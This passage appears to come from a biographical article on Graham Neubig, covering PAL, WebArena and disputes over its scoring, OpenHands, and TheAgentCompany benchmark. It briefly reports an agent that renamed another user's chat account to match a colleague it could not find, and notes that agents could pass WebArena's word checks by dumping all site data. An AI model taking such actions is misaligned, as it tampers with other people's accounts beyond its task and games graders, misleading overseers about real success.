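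One question concerns a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. Reasoning in prose, the model added 93 and 39 to get 132, then wrote 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the returned loaves should have been added, not subtracted. A correct program stores the four numbers under descriptive names and computes 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74. The interpreter does not check whether the sign is right, so it would have returned 62 if the model had written a minus in the program.

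PAL helps most with large numbers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, PAL solved 72.0% and prose reasoning 65.6%, both using Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time. Gao and her co-authors then made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. PAL solved 61.2% of these and prose reasoning 23.1%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the prose was nearly the same for the small and large numbers, so the errors were in the arithmetic rather than the reasoning.

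Without an interpreter to run its program, the model had to work out the result itself and solved only 23.2% of GSM8K. Variable names also mattered, although an interpreter ignores their meaning. Replacing them with single letters lowered the score in one test from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for reasoning in prose. Descriptive names presumably helped the model keep track of what each number stood for.

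PAL still failed on almost two fifths of the harder questions. The interpreter does the arithmetic correctly, so most of these errors must come from turning the question into a program. On ordinary GSM8K problems, PAL's advantage was modest once the models had more than one try. Gao and colleagues report that PAL scored 80.4% and prose reasoning 78.0% when each answer was chosen by majority vote over 40 attempts.

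### WebArena

PAL ran each program once, at the end, but tasks on websites call for an agent. *WebArena* (2023), a project led by Shuyan Zhou and Frank Xu, provides an environment for testing such agents. Neubig was the last of the paper's twelve authors.

Live websites make poor tests because their content changes and many block automated visitors. The team therefore built working copies that anyone can run on their own computers and reset to the same starting state. The copies include an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing a shop, all filled with data from real sites. Agents can also use a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. The team chose the types of site by reviewing about 200 examples from their own browsing histories.

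An agent can receive a page as a screenshot, as its underlying code or as an accessibility tree, which is a compact list of the page's buttons, links and text. Each item has a number, so an agent can press "Add to Cart" with the command `click [1582]`. The team wrote 812 tasks from 241 templates. In one, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on the map, and add the route to a file on the software site.

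WebArena scores the outcome of a task, since there are often several ways to reach it. For questions, it compares the agent's answer with a reference in one of three ways. Some answers must match exactly, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations. Others need only contain certain words, such as a name and an email address. Where the wording can vary, as with travel times, GPT-4 judges whether the answer and the reference mean the same. For tasks that change a site, a short program inspects the site afterwards. If the task is to post a question about whether one needs a car in New York, the program opens the latest post and checks that it is in the right forum and contains "a car in NYC". Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, and the agent should recognise this.

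The best agent in 2023 used GPT-4 and completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students attempted a sample of 170 tasks, one from each template, and completed 78.24% of them, taking 110 seconds per task on average. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the task or leaving part of it undone.

When GPT-4's instructions included advice to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and completed only 11.70% of all tasks. Without that advice, it completed 14.41%, but the share of impossible tasks it recognised fell from 78% to 44%. Neubig and his co-authors found the same trade-off that year when they trained models to decline questions. GPT-4 was also inconsistent on similar tasks, and completed every version of a task for only 4 of 61 templates.

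*VisualWebArena* (2024), which Jing Yu Koh led and Neubig co-authored, added 910 tasks that require an agent to understand images as well as text. The team also built an agent that receives screenshots with the usable items marked, so that it can more easily specify where to click. Agents that could process images still fell far short of people, who completed nearly all the tasks.

### Later scores and disputes about scoring

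WebArena scores rose quickly. An agent called SteP reached 33.5% in April 2024, and OpenAI's Operator reached 58.1% in January 2025. In May 2026, Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues reported in *cotomi Act* that an agent from the Japanese company NEC scored 75.7% on all the tasks. On the tasks from the human test, which they count as 179, it scored 80.4%, compared with 78.2% for the students. That lead is only about four tasks, and three annotators had corrected the agent's automatic scores, while the human figure was the one from 2023, so the comparison shows rough parity at most.

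Better models were only part of the improvement. Oyamada and colleagues kept the model fixed and raised its success rate on a revised version of WebArena from 40.6% to 53.3% by adding a plain description of what had changed on the page since the last step.

They corrected the scores by hand because the automatic scorer had accepted some failures and rejected some successes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) had already criticised all three ways of checking answers. Exact matching rejects a correct answer in different words. Checking for certain words lets an agent pass by listing everything on the site, such as every customer's details when the task is to find one customer. The GPT-4 judge was also unreliable, although Zhou and her colleagues had found it nearly perfect in their own tests. It accepted a wrong answer to a task that asks how long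 it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, for which the reference answer is 63 minutes.

The software company ServiceNow responded with a repaired version, *WebArena Verified*. The company kept the original sites but checked all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected faulty references. The new version replaces the word check with stricter comparisons and inspects the site's stored data after tasks that should change it. The agent must also report its answer in a fixed format that includes the type of operation and a specific reason for any failure, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* page. For one agent, these changes reduced the number of wrongly rejected successes by about 11%. Scores on the original and repaired versions are therefore not directly comparable. The whole set has also become harder to run. *Web$hell* (2026) covers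 only 789 tasks because its developers could no longer download the Wikipedia copy that the other 23 need.

Other groups have since built a broader successor, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026), which has 300 tasks on 20 sites. Of these tasks, 79 require the agent to use audio or video. Unlike WebArena, it resets its sites between tasks so that an agent's changes in one task don't affect the next. In November 2026, the coding agents Codex (from OpenAI, running GPT 6.1 Sol) and Claude Code (from Anthropic, running Claude Opus 5.5) shared the best score, 62.3%.

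## All Hands AI, OpenHands and his present roles (2024 to 2026)

Neubig had already started a company, Inspired Cognition, in 2021, according to Slator, which interviewed him in 2023. The PAL paper by Gao and colleagues lists both Inspired Cognition and Carnegie Mellon as affiliations for him and one co-author, Pengfei Liu.

Inspired Cognition developed tools for finding and fixing errors in AI systems. Its platform calculated quality scores for generated text and code and displayed the results in Zeno, an open-source program that Neubig worked on at Carnegie Mellon with the company's support. The company intended the tools for developers who cared about the quality of their system's output but were not necessarily experts in machine learning.

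Neubig used Zeno to compare OpenAI's GPT models with commercial translation systems. GPT-4 translated well into English, but it sometimes dropped small parts of very long sentences, which a human editor could easily miss because the result still read naturally. In roughly one in a thousand English-to-Japanese translations, a GPT model also repeated its answer in Latin letters, which Neubig traced to language textbooks in the training data. Developers who find such errors can forbid them in the prompt, or have the program retry when a translation is much longer or shorter than expected. Neubig told Slator that evaluating a system was becoming almost as hard as building one. His later biography at Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, mentions All Hands AI but not Inspired Cognition.

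### From OpenDevin to a company

In March 2024 the startup Cognition Labs demonstrated Devin, a commercial agent for software engineering. Programmers started an open-source alternative, OpenDevin, within a few weeks. noze's *OpenHands (formerly OpenDevin)* names Neubig, Robert Brennan and Xingyao Wang among the project's coordinators. *Free Agents* credits the software to Wang and a team from ten universities and companies, including Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois.

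On 15 July 2024, Neubig (2024) announced in *Introducing All Hands AI* that the three had founded a company to develop it. He expected coding agents to make engineers faster and perhaps let other people build useful software. Because the technology would be so powerful, he wanted everyone to be able to use and help improve it. A polished product and large experiments needed full-time staff and computing power, which volunteers alone could not provide.

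Neubig expanded on these reasons in 2025 as a guest, with Brennan, on the podcast Practical AI. He said that agents might drastically change how people develop software, and that he wanted developers to make that change themselves rather than have others make it for them. He also expected open agent software to keep up with closed products, because so many academics enjoy working on it and could share one platform. He limited this prediction to the software around the language model.

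The project became OpenHands on 3 September 2024. Two days later, the company announced $5 million in seed funding, led by the investment firm Menlo. *All Hands Announces $5M to Scale AI Agent for Software Development* (Brennan, 2024) also lists individual investors, including Soumith Chintala, who created the neural network toolkit PyTorch.

### How OpenHands fixes a bug

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50. A developer describes the problem to OpenHands, which sends the description to a language model with a list of available tools. The model might first propose searching the project for the word "delivery".

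OpenHands runs this command in a Docker container, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can damage on the developer's computer. The search returns a file containing the condition `total > 50`. OpenHands adds the command and its output to a record of events, then gives the model the updated record. The model can now propose the next action, changing the condition to `total >= 50`.

It then writes a test for an order of exactly 50 dollars and has OpenHands run all the project's tests. If one fails, OpenHands adds the error message to the record, and the model can open the failing test and correct its work. When all the tests pass, the agent can submit a pull request, a proposed change for a person to review. The model chooses all the actions, which OpenHands carries out and records.

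Brennan had built a simple version of this loop after growing tired of copying code and error messages between a chatbot and his editor. He recalled on Practical AI that early agents were good for tasks of about ten steps, while those of 2025 could manage hundreds.

At first, OpenHands had separate agents for different jobs, such as debugging and browsing, and one agent could delegate work to another. This worked poorly for software engineering, which somewhat surprised Neubig. A single agent that could write code, run it and browse the web handled most tasks if it had all the relevant information, and it was easier to maintain. The team kept some specialisation by loading extra instructions or tools for particular tasks.

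Finding the right file in a large project also proved easier than he had expected. Models could use the same basic search commands as a programmer, and in preliminary results a specialized code search tool made the agent faster without clearly making it more accurate. Editing was a bigger problem. Until shortly before the interview, most models often duplicated lines or failed to specify a change correctly. Many also kept repeating failed actions. Anthropic's Claude was better at avoiding both problems, and All Hands AI's hosted service used Claude 3.7 at the time.

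All Hands AI also trained its own models. Neubig wanted a fully open alternative, lower costs, and the ability to adapt a model to a customer's code or programming language. The company trained another model to assess whether an agent was on course to solve its task. It could use this model to stop an agent that had gone wrong, or to start several attempts and continue only the most promising one.

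### Measuring agents at work

Wang, Li and colleagues, including Neubig, described the platform in *OpenHands* (2024), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They tested it on 15 benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the code, and its change must pass tests it has not seen. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands solved 78 of the issues (26%). On WebArena, it completed about 15% of the tasks, less than half the score of SteP, an agent designed for web tasks. The paper presented OpenHands as a generalist that was competitive across many kinds of work, rather than the best at each.

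*TheAgentCompany* (2024), by Xu, Song and colleagues, again including Neubig, tested agents on office work. The team built a simulated software firm with its own websites for code, documents, project planning and chat. Language models played colleagues whom the agents could ask for information. The 175 tasks covered software engineering, project management, human resources, finance and administration.

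Many of the tasks are long, so the team divided them into checkpoints worth one or more points. An agent that earns r of the n available points receives

S = 0.5 · r/n + 0.5 · F

where F is 1 if it has completed the whole task and 0 otherwise. An agent with three of four points therefore scores 0.375, while one with all four scores 1. The formula gives some credit for progress but keeps a large reward for finishing, since half-done work may be of little use to an employer.

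The agents ran on OpenHands. In December 2024 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24.0% of the tasks and scored 34.4% with partial credit. It took about 29 steps and cost more than six dollars per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro later completed 30.3% and scored 39.3% with partial credit. The models generally did better on software engineering than on administrative and financial tasks, although many people would find the programming harder. One agent could not find the right colleague on the chat system, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

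Business Insider called the results "disastrous" in April 2025. Neubig was more measured, saying in a quotation on his ExpertFile page that agents might speed up part of a person's work but "are likely not a replacement for all tasks at the moment". The benchmark results supported this, since even the best agent left more than two thirds of the tasks unfinished. Later WebArena scores show that agents have improved greatly, so results from early 2025 are a poor guide to what they can do now.

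His own team already relied on agents by then. Neubig told Practical AI that OpenHands had made 209 commits, or recorded changes, to its own code in three months, while the most active human had made 142. These counts do not reflect the size or difficulty of the changes. He liked to give the agent instructions by phone as he walked to work and review its pull request when he arrived. One drawback was that the agent solved many of the easy issues that new volunteers would have used to learn the code.

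People still had to check the results. Brennan warned that without review, an agent may duplicate an existing function or extend one until it runs to thousands of lines, and that a project can eventually become impossible to repair.

Neubig wants to make software easier to create because he expects AI to improve people's lives largely through software. In talks about coding agents, he cites the 2024 Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, which went partly to AI researchers, as a sign of what computing can do for other fields.

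### The company since 2025

All Hands AI now trades as OpenHands. In November 2025 it announced an $18.8 million Series A, its first large investment round after the seed funding (Brennan, 2025, *We've Just Raised $18.8M to Build the Open Standard for Autonomous Software Development*). Madrona led the round, and Menlo Ventures and Fujitsu Ventures were among the other investors. The two announced rounds total $23.8 million.

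The company gives individual developers its agent software for free and charges organisations for features that large teams need, such as access controls, records of agents' actions, and shared management. Brennan promised that all its research on code generation would go into the open-source project, and put about a third of the engineering team on that research. He also reported that early business customers had halved their backlogs of maintenance work, but did not name them or say how this was measured.

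Developers can use the OpenHands software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made components, to build OpenHands agents into their own products. In June 2026 the company added Agent Canvas, a new main interface. Greene explains in *Introducing Agent Canvas* that developers had begun to automate routine work instead of starting every agent by hand. For example, they can now have an agent review each new pull request or check for outdated components every Monday.

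Agent Canvas can run agents on a laptop, a remote machine or a company's own servers. A user can assign a cheap model to simple tasks and a stronger one to difficult tasks, which Neubig had hoped to do with the company's own models in 2025. Agent Canvas can also run Claude Code and Codex through a shared protocol. The company therefore depends less on having the best agent, since customers can use a competitor's agent and still pay OpenHands to manage it.

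Development has continued quickly. Agent Canvas had eight releases in August 2026, according to Vinson's *OpenHands in August*. The changes included safer model settings and a live view of each stage of an automated task.

Neubig has also tried to measure more of the work that such agents do. In an article for DevOps.com in April 2026, he criticized most benchmarks for testing only one ability. SWE-bench, for example, covers only repairs to open-source Python projects. A year earlier, on Practical AI, he had described an alternative, which was to identify the common uses of OpenHands and choose benchmarks to match. These uses included gathering information from the web, writing tests, updating software versions and repairing pull requests with failing tests or conflicting changes.

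The company now publishes the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard for coding agents. It is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Neubig's recent activity there includes work on displaying results from agents that use the shared protocol.

He therefore helps to choose the tests for a product that his company sells. A company in this position could favour tests that suit its own agent, even if it reports every score correctly. But the OpenHands code is open, so other researchers can inspect the agent and repeat the tests. Many of the benchmarks also come from outside the company. By 2025 academic partners had added 20 to its evaluation software, and Neubig often invited the creators of other benchmarks to contribute theirs. *TheAgentCompany* is also public, and other groups can run it with agents unrelated to OpenHands.

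As of December 2026, Neubig is still an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon and chief scientist of the company. The OpenHands team page lists Brennan as chief executive and Wang as chief AI officer, so all three founders remain at the company.

Neubig also has an award from Schmidt Sciences' Science of Trustworthy AI programme, listed as AI Safety Science on an earlier version of the award page. He and his Carnegie Mellon colleague Maarten Sap are developing a simulation environment for assessing safety risks that arise when users, agents and tools interact. For example, an agent may handle a harmless request safely but cause damage when the request is ambiguous or a tool returns misleading information. A simulation lets researchers study such cases without putting real accounts or data at risk.
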